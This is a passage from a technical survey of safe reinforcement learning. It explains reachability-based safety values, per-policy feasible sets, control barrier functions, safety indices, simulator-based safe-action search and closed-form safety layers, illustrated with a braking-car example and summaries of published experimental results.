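| 0.999 | 10.04 | 2,301 |
| No discount | 10 | No guaranteed rate |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the car at 12 m/s gets a value of about +3.1, although it is certain to crash. The boundary converges to the true one as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but learning slows down. The right discount also depends on the time step, because shorter steps mean more discounting between the decision and the crash.

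*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the discount as ad hoc, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) looks for updates that contract without changing which states count as safe. Fisac and colleagues' version is still widely used, for example in Li and colleagues' *Safe Score Matching*, with $\gamma = 0.999$.

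### One policy's feasible set and the largest one

A policy that follows only the safety value always takes the safest action, which for the car means braking whenever it is moving. A useful policy also has to collect reward, so the agent needs a measure of how safe its own, less cautious behaviour is.

Each policy has its own feasible set, the states from which that policy stays safe forever. A car that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² can stop within 10 metres only from 6.3 m/s or slower. At 8 m/s, 10 metres from an obstacle, it will crash, but the state is not doomed, because a policy that brakes harder would stop in time. A policy's feasible set is always contained in the largest feasible set, and the two are equal only if the policy stays safe from every state where some policy can.

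The safety value of a fixed policy satisfies the same recursion without the maximum:

$$V^\pi(s) = \min\bigl(g(s),\, V^\pi(s')\bigr).$$

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses this value as a constraint. From starting states in the largest feasible set, the policy must satisfy $V^\pi(s) \ge 0$ while maximizing reward. From doomed starting states, no policy can meet the constraint, so the goal is only to minimize the worst violation. If the starting states cover the largest feasible set, any policy that meets the constraint has that set as its own feasible set.

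The agent does not know in advance which states are doomed, so Yu and colleagues impose the constraint everywhere and use a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state, as feasible actor-critic does. At doomed states the multipliers grow to a cap, and the policy there ignores reward and minimises the violation, as intended. In the interior of the feasible set the safety value is positive, so the multiplier can fall again. Zhang and colleagues' objection that large multipliers can spread to neighbouring feasible states still applies.

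Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges almost surely to a locally optimal policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a step-size schedule that updates the value estimates fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. The experiments use neural networks in continuous spaces, so the proof doesn't cover them. The same constraint can enforce a budget if the margin $g$ is the remaining budget.

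Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the current policy's feasible set more directly. Where CPO usually spends its early updates on cost alone, feasible policy iteration repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the return of the current policy.
2. Find the states from which the current policy stays safe forever.
3. Inside that region, change the policy to raise the return. Outside it, change the policy to reduce the danger.

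When the car brakes at no more than 2 m/s², its region at 10 metres covers speeds up to 6.3 m/s. Within that region, the update can start improving reward at once. At higher speeds, the update makes the car brake harder. The region extends to 7.7 m/s once the car brakes at 3 m/s², and to the full 10 m/s at 5 m/s². Yang and colleagues prove that, for deterministic, finite problems, the region never shrinks, the return inside it never falls, and both converge to the best possible at a geometric rate.

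To represent the states from which a policy stays safe, an algorithm needs a function that separates them from the rest and whose update is a contraction. One choice is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. It is zero if the policy never violates the constraint and close to 1 just before a violation. Learning it requires only a yes-or-no signal for violations, not a margin. However, a doomed state has a value close to zero if the violation is far away. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a violation 500 steps away, the value is 0.007, which a neural network will not reliably distinguish from zero.

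### What the experiments found

Yu and colleagues first tested their method on a problem with a known answer. A point moves along a line, its position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5, and it can accelerate by at most 0.5. Stopping from velocity $v$ takes a distance of $v^2$. At a velocity of 3 the point needs 9 of the 10 available units, and above 3.16 it cannot stop in time from any position. Only about 42% of the states that satisfy the constraint are feasible. The learned feasible set closely matched the one from a numerical solver. A planner constrained by a barrier function found a smaller set, as hand-built barrier functions usually do.

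In the second task, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extends outside the permitted altitude band of 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The off-policy version of the method, which learns from stored past experience, followed the circle closely where it lay inside the band and had no violations at the end of training. The version with a barrier function stayed inside the band but flew horizontally and mostly ignored the circle. The Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty earned more reward by leaving the band. In three Safety Gym tasks, where the agent received sensor readings instead of the exact state, the new method had the fewest violations and similar or better returns.

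These results describe the policy after training. Yu and colleagues report that their agent violated the constraint more often early in training, because it explores up to the boundary of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it.

Later tests of the same method were less favourable. Li and colleagues reran it on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a speed limit, training each method five times:

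| Method | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: steps over limit | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: steps over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy version of Yu and colleagues' method | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| CAL, a Lagrangian method | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| RESPO, another reachability method | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| Safe Score Matching | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

In two of its five HalfCheetah runs, Yu and colleagues' method broke the speed limit at almost every step. A constraint on the true safety value would forbid this, so either the learned value must have been inaccurate or the reward and multiplier must have been poorly balanced. RESPO had ten times as many training steps as the other methods.

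Safe Score Matching addresses a different problem, which is that safe actions can fall into separate groups. If an obstacle is straight ahead, steering left or right may be safe while driving on is not. The usual policy network outputs a bell curve over actions, and one wide enough to cover both sides peaks in the middle. Li and colleagues use a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action in several small steps and can therefore keep both options. In states that the learned safety value rates as feasible, training pushes these steps towards higher reward among the actions rated safe. In other states, it pushes them towards a smaller worst violation.

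Safe Score Matching did best on the main measure of task performance in two simulated quadrotor tasks and one with an F-16 aircraft. Each method also predicted which starting states it would stay safe from, and Li and colleagues checked the predictions by running the policy. Safe Score Matching's "safe" predictions were right more often than any other method's on the F-16 and the more complex quadrotor. On the simpler quadrotor, RESPO's predictions were more accurate and covered more states than Safe Score Matching's.

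Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) tested their algorithm on the braking car in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. The state is the distance and speed, the car can only coast or brake, and the task cost penalises braking effort, jerky changes and remaining speed. Their danger measure extends $\gamma^N$ so that larger violations count for more. Each update starts from two directions in policy-parameter space, one that raises the return and one that lowers the danger. If these conflict, the algorithm removes from each direction the part that works against the other, then adds the results with positive weights.

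For example, suppose the return direction is $(1, 0)$ and the safety direction is $(-1, 1)$. The correction changes them to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$. A small enough step along any mixture of the corrected directions with positive weights improves both return and safety.

After 1,600 updates, the policy stopped the car in time from all 15 test states, at an average cost 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped it in time from all 15, but at a cost 39.44% above the optimum. Three other constrained methods hit the wall from at least one starting state. The learned boundary followed the true stopping curve over most of the state space but deviated from it in regions the car had rarely visited.

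On four harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the method's violation rate was between 0.3% and 4.9%, the lowest of all methods tested on three of them. In the car-and-goal task, it had a violation rate of 0.48% and a return of 28.6, compared with 46.9% and 12.7 for CPO. With a racing car, its return was 13.9 at a 4.5% violation rate, while the method with the highest return reached 25.9 at 83.6%.

The proof that each update improves both return and safety assumes exact update directions, but the experiments only estimate them. The proof also covers only the danger averaged over starting states, so an update can make individual states more dangerous.

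### When the next state is random

With random transitions, a constraint that must hold almost surely depends on the worst next state that can occur, however unlikely it is. The recursion becomes

$$V(s) = \min\Bigl(g(s),\ \max_a \min_{s' \text{ possible}} V(s')\Bigr).$$

Averaging over next states, as ordinary value functions do, can hide the risk of a crash. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 5 with probability 0.99 and to a crash worth −1 otherwise. The average is 4.94, which looks safe, but one attempt in a hundred ends in a crash. Yu and colleagues use such an average in their training target, which is harmless only because they assume deterministic dynamics. The equation in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the worst case over an outside disturbance but still averages over the remaining randomness.

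An agent that learns from samples cannot observe the worst case directly. Castellano and colleagues, whose 2022 work on minimum budgets came up earlier, studied how to learn it from a damage signal, a bit that is 1 if a transition did harm and 0 otherwise. The agent needs neither a margin nor a model. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, all unmarked at first. It marks a pair when it observes damage from that pair, or when the pair leads to a state where every action is already marked, and it never removes a mark. They call the table a barrier, but it is not a barrier function in the control engineering sense.

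In the chain, the agent marks the slide out of state 4 as unsafe after the first crash. It marks the slide out of state 3 on its next visit there, and the forward action in state 2 the next time it takes that action. Identifying the whole feasible set this way takes three crashes, because every slide from state 3 ends in state 5. The agent needs no discounting or averaging, because one harmful outcome is enough to rule out an action that must be safe with probability one.

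Every mark is correct, but the absence of a mark is only weak evidence of safety. If an action does harm once in 1,000 tries, an agent needs about 4,600 tries to have a 99% chance of seeing it. The agent also has to cause harm to learn the full table, since marks can spread only after a harmful outcome has occurred. The table works only if states recur, which they do not in a continuous space.

### How far ahead must an agent look?

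In the chain, a doomed agent crashes within two steps, so planning two steps ahead is enough to recognise every doomed state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2021), Thomas, Luo and Ma call doomed states irrecoverable and assume that every such state leads to a violation within a fixed horizon of $H$ steps, whatever the agent does.

Under this assumption a finite penalty can enforce safety. Suppose the environment is deterministic, rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and after a violation the agent receives $-C$ at every step forever. An agent that enters a doomed state collects at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$. An agent that stays in the feasible set collects at least $r_{\min}$ throughout. Staying safe is always worth more if

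$$r_{\min} > r_{\max}\,(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H, \qquad\text{or}\qquad C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty must exceed 0.22 for a horizon of 20 steps and 151 for a horizon of 500 steps. This threshold exists because the accident is certain to happen within $H$ steps. Sauté RL has no such general threshold, because an accident there can be arbitrarily unlikely or far away.

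For the car, the delay is longest just above the feasible speed, where full braking almost saves it. From just over 10 m/s, the car takes about 2 seconds to reach the wall, or 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. From just over 30 m/s, 90 metres away, it takes about 6 seconds, or 60 steps. A planner tuned at city speeds would therefore not look far enough ahead on a motorway. For many systems nobody knows $H$, and it may not exist. For example, a weak motor might be able to hold a pole up only if the pole leans less than a certain angle. Just past that angle the pole is certain to fall, but the closer it starts to the angle, the longer the fall takes, with no upper limit.

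Thomas and colleagues' algorithm learns a model of the dynamics and trains the policy partly on short continuations simulated with that model, applying the penalty wherever the model predicts a violation. It can identify doomed states only as accurately as the model predicts the next $H$ steps.

### What a learned safety value does not certify

A safety value of zero or more proves that a state is feasible only if the value is exact. A neural network approximates the value from a limited sample of transitions, and its errors matter most near the boundary of the feasible set, where a small error can change the value's sign.

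Li and colleagues show that if the learned value is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ wherever the algorithm uses it, then accepting only states and actions with an estimated value of at least $\varepsilon$ never admits a doomed one. But they assume such an $\varepsilon$ without establishing it, and their experiments accept any estimated value of zero or more. In one test, on the more complex quadrotor, 2.2% of 500 episodes violated the constraint. Comparing 32 candidate actions per state instead of 8 reduced this to zero, with some loss of accuracy.

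Classical grid methods can also miss some unsafe states, because they ignore the error from replacing a continuous space with grid points. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) point this out in *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* and compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the true value. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a proven bound on the error in learned values into two sets, one certain to lie inside the true set of states that can reach the target and one certain to contain it. Its demonstration uses a double integrator, which has the same two state variables as the braking car, position and velocity. Proving such a bound over the whole state space becomes much harder with more variables.

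Another option is to leave the learned value uncertified and check each action before taking it. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) treat the learned policy as an untrusted oracle and use a supervisor to check it. For the car, the supervisor could simulate the proposed action followed by full braking, and allow the action only if the simulated car stops before the wall. Safety then depends on the model of the brakes and the road, and an error in the learned value can reduce only the reward.

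## How do barrier functions and safety indices keep the state inside a safe set?

A barrier function $h$ of the state is zero or more inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. A filter keeps the state in the set forever by limiting how fast $h$ may fall. Checking this limit takes only the current state and the proposed action, so it can replace a supervisor that simulates a full stop before every action and repeats nearly the same calculation each time.

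### The barrier condition

In continuous time, the condition is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha > 0$ is a constant that the designer chooses. Deep inside the set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where $h = 0$, it may not fall at all. To see that $h$ never becomes negative, multiply it by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

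$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t} h\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h\right) \ge 0.$$

The product never decreases, so $h(t) \ge e^{-\alpha t} h(0)$, which is zero or more if the state starts in the set.

Computers choose actions at intervals, so there is also a discrete version:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1.$$

After $t$ steps, $h$ is at least $(1-\eta)^t h(s_0)$, which again is never negative. The fraction $\eta$ corresponds to $\alpha$ times the step length. With $\eta = 1$, the condition only requires the next state to be in the set.

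Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a state stays in a set exactly when $h$ does not decrease at the set's boundary. They also report that, conversely, if the set is closed and bounded, its boundary is smooth, and some controller can keep the state inside, then $h$ meets the barrier condition with some increasing function $\alpha(h)$ in place of $\alpha h$. The linear version is the simplest choice and still common, as in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026).

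### The braking car

Let $x$ be the car's distance from the wall, $v$ its speed and $u$ its acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. Then $dx/dt = -v$ and $dv/dt = u$. With a maximum braking strength of $b = 5$ m/s², a suitable barrier is

$$h = x - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

the distance that would remain after a full stop. This is the safety value of the car, so the safe set is the whole feasible set.

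At 20 metres and 10 m/s, $h$ is 10. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{v}{b}\,u = -10 - 2u,$$

and the condition $-10 - 2u \ge -10\alpha$ becomes $u \le 5\alpha - 5$.

| $\alpha$ | Highest acceleration allowed at 20 m (m/s²) | Distance at which a car at 10 m/s must stop accelerating (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | +5 | 15 |

All three settings keep the car from hitting the wall, and all three require full braking when it is 10 metres away at 10 m/s. They differ in how early they restrict the car. At the same speed but 20 metres away, $\alpha = 0.5$ already requires braking, although the car could stop in half that distance, while $\alpha = 2$ still allows it to accelerate at 5 m/s² for the moment. An $\alpha$ of zero would require full braking whenever the car moves. Ames and colleagues note that some earlier versions of the theory required that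 $h$ never fall, which is stricter than necessary for safety.

A very large $\alpha$ is dangerous if the car chooses its acceleration only every 0.1 seconds. At 11 metres and 10 m/s, $h$ is 1, and $\alpha = 100$ allows full acceleration. After 0.1 seconds at 5 m/s², the car is 9.98 metres from the wall but needs 11.03 metres to stop, so it can no longer avoid a crash. The discrete condition rules this action out because it checks the resulting state.

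### The filter

The usual filter finds the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposes, $u_\pi$. It solves

$$\min_u\ \|u - u_\pi\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\bigl(f(x) + g(x)\,u\bigr) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

Here $f(x) + g(x)u$ is the rate at which the state changes. Engineers call such dynamics control-affine because the action enters only through a term proportional to it. This makes the constraint linear in $u$, and the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly at every step. With one barrier and no limits on the action, the solution has an explicit formula. For the car, the filter returns the smaller of the proposed acceleration and the limit. If the policy proposes 3 m/s² at 20 metres and 10 m/s, the filter returns 0 with $\alpha = 1$ and 3 m/s² with $\alpha = 2$.

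The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. A car 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s has $h = 0$, and the filter applies full braking. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under disturbances, the filter still keeps the state in a larger set. If a disturbance makes $h$ fall at most $w$ faster than the model predicts, $h$ stays above $-w/\alpha$. With $w = 0.5$ m/s and $\alpha = 1$, the car could overshoot by half a metre, so the designer can define $h$ as if the wall were half a metre closer.

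This bound requires reserve braking strength, because outside the safe set the condition requires $h$ to rise. At 10 metres and 12 m/s, where $h = -4.4$, the condition with $\alpha = 1$ requires braking at 6.8 m/s², which the car can't do. Computing $h$ with a cautious braking strength, such as 4 m/s² when the brakes can usually manage 5 m/s², provides some reserve.

### What goes wrong with a simpler barrier

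The distance to the wall, $h = x$, does not work as a barrier for keeping the car from hitting it, because its rate of change, $-v$, does not contain the acceleration $u$. The barrier condition becomes $v \le \alpha x$, which no choice of $u$ can affect at that instant. With $\alpha = 1$, a car 20 metres from the wall at 19 m/s meets the condition, so the filter lets it accelerate, although it needs 36 metres to stop. A moment later, the condition fails for every possible action.

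*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that such a barrier cannot be enforced even with unlimited acceleration, because the action must appear in the first derivative of $h$, a property called relative degree one. In discrete time the action does affect the next position, but over 0.1 seconds a car under full braking travels only 2.5 centimetres less than one that is coasting.

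One remedy is to apply the condition twice, which is the idea behind exponential and high-order barrier functions. Instead of hoping that $v \le \alpha x$ holds, the designer makes $h_1 = \alpha x - v$ a barrier of its own. Its derivative contains $u$, and a second condition with a constant $\alpha_2$ gives

$$u \le \alpha_2(\alpha x - v) - \alpha v.$$

This works if the car has unlimited braking. At the edge of the new set, where $v = \alpha x$, the required braking is $\alpha v$. With $\alpha = 1$ and a speed of 10 m/s, that is 10 m/s², twice what the car can do. A car 15 metres from the wall at 15 m/s is in the new set but needs 22.5 metres to stop. In such states, the quadratic program has no solution if it includes the brake limit, and otherwise returns a braking command the car cannot carry out. A function is therefore a valid barrier only if some available action meets the condition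 at every state in the set. The original $h = x - v^2/(2b)$ meets this requirement because it never requires braking harder than $b$ inside the set.

### Safety indices

Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka developed a closely related method in 2014, the safe set algorithm. It uses a safety index $\phi$ with the opposite sign, so that $\phi \le 0$ is safe. The designer starts from a function $\phi_0$ that describes the constraint, such as the required distance minus the actual one, and adds its derivatives:

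$$\phi = \phi_0^* + k_1\dot\phi_0 + \dots + k_n\phi_0^{(n)}.$$

Here $\phi_0^*$ is $\phi_0$ or a reshaped version of it that has the same safe states. The sum includes enough derivatives for the action to appear in the first derivative of $\phi$. The roots of $1 + k_1 s + \dots + k_n s^n = 0$ must be negative real numbers, which prevents the system from overshooting the original constraint.

When the safety index $\phi \ge 0$, the filter requires $\dot\phi \le -\eta$ for a constant $\eta \ge 0$; otherwise it leaves the policy's action unchanged. A barrier function instead limits how fast the state can approach the edge of the safe set, and this limit tightens gradually as the state gets closer.

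For a robot that must stay at least $d_{\min}$ from an obstacle, a common index is

$$\phi = \sigma + d_{\min}^{\,n} - d^{\,n} - k\dot d,$$

where $d$ is the distance, $\sigma$ is an extra margin, and $n$ and $k$ set the shape. The term $-k\dot d$ raises the index when the robot approaches quickly. Liu and Tomizuka showed that if actions are unlimited, some action always satisfies the condition at $\phi = 0$.

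Real motors and brakes have limits, so the parameters have to suit them. Zhao, He and Liu (2021) derive a rule for this in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*. If $v_{\max}$ is the highest speed relative to the obstacle and $a_{\min}$, a negative number, is the strongest braking, the rule sets $\eta = 0$ and requires

$$\frac{n\,(\sigma + d_{\min}^{\,n} + k v_{\max})^{\frac{n-1}{n}}}{k} \le \frac{-a_{\min}}{v_{\max}}.$$

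The worst case in the proof is a robot heading straight for the obstacle at top speed. If full braking keeps the safety index from rising in that state, then every other state also has an action that keeps it from rising.

With $n = 1$ the left side is $1/k$. For a car with a top speed of 20 m/s and brakes of 5 m/s², the rule gives $k \ge 4$. Leaving out the margins, the car must then keep a distance of at least $4v$, which is 80 metres at 20 m/s and 40 metres at 10 m/s. It could stop in 40 and 10 metres respectively. The rule uses only the top speed and the braking limit, but it makes the safe set much smaller than the feasible one. A larger $k$ makes it easier to find a safe action but keeps the robot further away. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, raising $k$ lowered the return, so they recommend the smallest $k$ that leaves a safe action in every state.

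### Searching with a simulator

The quadratic program needs the formulas $f$ and $g$, which a designer may not have for a complicated robot. Zhao, He and Liu's implicit safe set algorithm needs only a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. An action counts as safe if the next state's index is at most $\max\{\phi - \eta,\, 0\}$.

If the proposed action is unsafe, the algorithm searches outwards from it in several random directions. In each direction, it doubles its step until it finds a safe action or leaves the permitted range. If it finds a safe action, it locates the edge of the safe region by repeatedly halving the gap between that action and the last unsafe one. It then picks the edge point closest to the proposed action. To test an action, the algorithm advances the simulator by one step, computes the safety index and resets the simulator. If no direction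 succeeds, it tries finer and finer grids of actions until it finds a safe one, then searches between that action and the proposed one.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this keeps a robot on a flat surface within its safe set. They assume deterministic motion, a perfect simulator, and a robot that can produce every combination of acceleration and turning within its limits. They also assume that time steps are almost infinitely short and that only one obstacle at a time is close enough to matter. With two such obstacles, steering away from one could mean steering towards the other.

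*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to steps of a realistic length. In a simulation with steps of 0.01 seconds, a filter that enforced the continuous-time condition let the index jump to a large positive value, which shows why the extension is necessary. The discrete-time version brought the index steadily below zero. The new rule sets the margin $\sigma$ above the largest distance the robot can close in one step, which is 2 metres for a car at 20 m/s with steps of 0.1 seconds. A further component stops the robot from circling an obstacle at a constant distance, so that a robot that starts in an unsafe state returns to the safe set in finite time.

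The experiments ran PPO with the filter on eight Safety Gym tasks, with five random seeds per task. The table covers the four tasks with four obstacles. Each number is a fraction of the value for PPO without a filter, and the cost rate is calculated over all of training.

| Task | Lagrangian PPO: return | Lagrangian PPO: cost rate | CPO: return | CPO: cost rate | Safety index filter: return | Safety index filter: cost rate |
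|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goal, small hazards | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Reach goal, large hazards | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Reach goal, pillars | 1.04 | 0.16 | 1.06 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Push box, large hazards | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0 |

The filtered agent had no violations in any of the eight tasks, even during training. Across these tasks, it averaged 95% of the return of the three constrained methods used for comparison, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. It also had no violations when controlling a four-legged robot with 12 motors, where it earned the highest return of any method.

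The filter had a large advantage in these tests because it used the same physics simulator as the test environment. Its predictions were therefore exact, which they would not be for a physical robot. Zhao and colleagues leave learned models, and the errors they would introduce, to future work.

The search is also slow. It took 0.076 seconds on average with ten directions for the simple robot, and 0.46 seconds with twenty for the four-legged one. A robot that chooses an action every 0.1 seconds could not wait 0.46 seconds, although the directions are independent and could run in parallel. In a test on the simple robot, simulation took about 98% of the time. Searching fewer directions is faster but finds worse actions. Using three directions instead of ten cut the return by about a quarter.

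### Learning the unknown part of the dynamics

When a rough model is available, the agent can learn what the model leaves out. RL-CBF, which Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) present in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, assumes dynamics of the form

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t + d(s_t),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are known and $d$ is not. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an error bar, estimates $d$ from the observed transitions. The error bars shrink as data accumulate. The filter applies the discrete barrier condition to the worst value of $d$ within the error bars, so it starts out cautious and becomes less so as the agent learns.

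Sometimes no available action meets the condition. The program therefore includes a slack variable $\varepsilon$, the amount by which an action may miss the condition, and penalizes it heavily, for example by $10^{12}$ per unit. If $\varepsilon$ is always zero, the state stays in the safe set with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the error bars don't contain the true value. If the slack is sometimes positive but never exceeds a bound $\varepsilon_{\max}$ in the larger set where $h \ge -\varepsilon_{\max}/\eta$, the state stays in that larger set with the same probability. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_{\max} = 0.1$, $h$ could fall to −0.2.

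Cheng and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks:

- **Pendulum.** A motor had to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. The known model overstated both its mass and its length by 40%. The filtered agents never left the safe region during training, while the same algorithms without a filter left it by a wide margin. Under the first policy, the pendulum stayed near the edge of the region, where the filter did the minimum needed to hold it. By the end, the filter no longer had to intervene.
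- **Car following.** The agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep 2 metres from its neighbours while saving fuel. Its model left out drag and described the other drivers inaccurately. The filtered agents never broke the distance limit, whereas almost every run without the filter had collisions, even late in training. One of the two filtered agents never learned to drive efficiently, but it still did not crash.

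At its limit, the pendulum's motor could accelerate the pendulum about three times as hard as gravity could, which probably helps explain why a barrier on the angle alone was enough. Cheng and colleagues describe having a valid safe set in advance as a significant assumption, since computing one is hard.

The guarantee also holds with probability less than one unless the dynamics are known exactly. An error bar of two standard deviations contains the true value about 95% of the time at a single state, but an agent stays safe for a whole episode only if the error bars are right at every state it visits. In the car-following task, the simulated accelerations included Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so no filter could have guaranteed safety with probability one.

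*Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) combines a Gaussian process with a safety index and the black-box search. Under its theorem, if the index is zero or below now, it stays there at the next step with probability $1-\delta$. The guarantee covers one step at a time, so it is much weaker over a long episode.

### Learning the barrier

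If nobody can write down a barrier, a neural network can learn one. The proof that $h$ stays non-negative requires the barrier condition to hold at every state in the set, but training checks it only at sampled states, so a learned barrier can violate the condition at states that were not sampled.

Luo and Ma (2021) reduce this risk in *Learning Barrier Certificates* with adversarial training, which concentrates on states where the barrier performs badly. They also learn the dynamics, and they add a term to the training objective that rewards a larger safe region, to give the agent room to explore. On simple tasks with two to four state variables, their agents had no violations during training, while earlier methods had hundreds before reaching a decent reward. The safety argument assumes that the learned dynamics are calibrated, meaning that the model's uncertainty estimates cover its errors.

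*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces safe set actor-critic, which learns a safety index from experience without a model of the dynamics. If only actual violations are penalised, the penalties stop once the policy becomes safe, and the agent gradually loses what it learned about the danger. Safe set actor-critic instead penalises actions that raise the index too much. Such actions don't always cause violations, so the agent can still be penalised after violations have stopped. The method aims for zero violations only once training has converged, and the agent still violates constraints during training.

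Camera images make the problem harder, because there is no short list of state variables on which to define $h$. In *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) train one network to compress each image into a short vector and a second to predict how an action changes that vector. A third network, trained on labels from a safety detector, predicts whether a vector is unsafe. They also train a function to be positive on safe vectors, be negative on unsafe ones, and satisfy a version of the barrier condition. The policy's training objective penalizes violations of these requirements, but no filter checks the policy's actions.

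On six Safety Gym tasks, the trained agent had fewer violations than LAMBDA and Safe-SLAC, two earlier methods that also learned a model from images. Over all of training, it had fewer violations than both on five of the six tasks. Its return was similar to or better than other methods' on most tasks, with one box-pushing task as the main exception.

This differs from a real barrier function in several ways. The condition applies to the expected next vector, so it can hide a rare accident, as a safety value averaged over next states can. The unsafe labels are predictions, and the robot's only camera faces forwards, so it may not see a hazard beside it. Zhan and colleagues say that their method has no formal guarantee and that violations are unavoidable in this setting.

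An alternative is to build the barrier from a set already known to be safe and to use learning only for speed. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) does this for convex sets, which have no dents or holes. The method finds the factor by which the set must be scaled for its edge to pass through the current state. This factor is below 1 inside the set, 1 at the edge and above 1 outside, so it shows how close the state is to the edge without a hand-designed function. Older filters based on such sets typically intervene only at the edge, but here a single parameter sets how early the filter intervenes, as $\alpha$ does for the car. If disturbances are bounded, the filter guarantees that the constraints hold, and it steers the state back towards the set if it starts outside. Where the quadratic program is too slow, a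 learned approximation can replace it, but the guarantee covers only the exact program.

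## How does a safety layer correct an action?

The barrier and safety-index filters need equations of motion, a simulator or a learned model of how the state changes. A safety layer also picks the nearest allowed action, but it can work with less information. The layer in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) learns only how an action changes the constrained quantity. The paper had in view systems such as data-centre cooling, where operators have logs of temperatures and pressures but cannot describe mathematically the policy that produced them.

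### The closed form

Call the constrained quantity the safety signal $c(s)$, for example a temperature, and let it have a limit $C$. Dalal and colleagues assume that over one step

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)\cdot a.$$

The sensitivity $g(s)$ has one number for each component of the action. A small neural network computes it from the state, and training fits the formula to recorded transitions by least squares. The layer then looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal $a_\pi$ that keeps the predicted signal within the limit:

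$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\|a - a_\pi\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(s) + g(s)\cdot a \le C.$$

If the proposal already meets the limit, it is the solution. Otherwise the nearest allowed action lies exactly on the limit. Moving at right angles to $g$ does not change the prediction, so the shortest way there is straight along $-g$. Putting $a = a_\pi - \lambda g$ into $c(s) + g\cdot a = C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

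$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{c(s) + g\cdot a_\pi - C}{g\cdot g}\right\}, \qquad a^* = a_\pi - \lambda g.$$

Suppose the sensitivity is $(1,1)$, the signal is 0, the limit is 1 and the policy proposes $(1,1)$. The predicted signal is 2, so $\lambda = (2-1)/2 = 0.5$. The corrected action is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a predicted signal of 1. The action $(1,0)$ would also meet the limit, but it is further from the proposed action.

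With several constraints, the layer computes a $\lambda$ for each and corrects the action only for the constraint with the largest $\lambda$. The calculation takes about three lines of code.

### The original tests

Dalal and colleagues used four simulated tasks. In two of them, a ball on a line or in a cube follows a moving target, and the agent sets the ball's velocity. In the other two, a spaceship in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena flies to a fixed target, and the agent controls its thrust. Touching a wall ends the episode. Each wall has its own constraint, which takes effect 0.1 units from the wall in the ball tasks and 0.05 units from it in the spaceship tasks. The regions are 1 unit wide in the ball tasks and the corridor.

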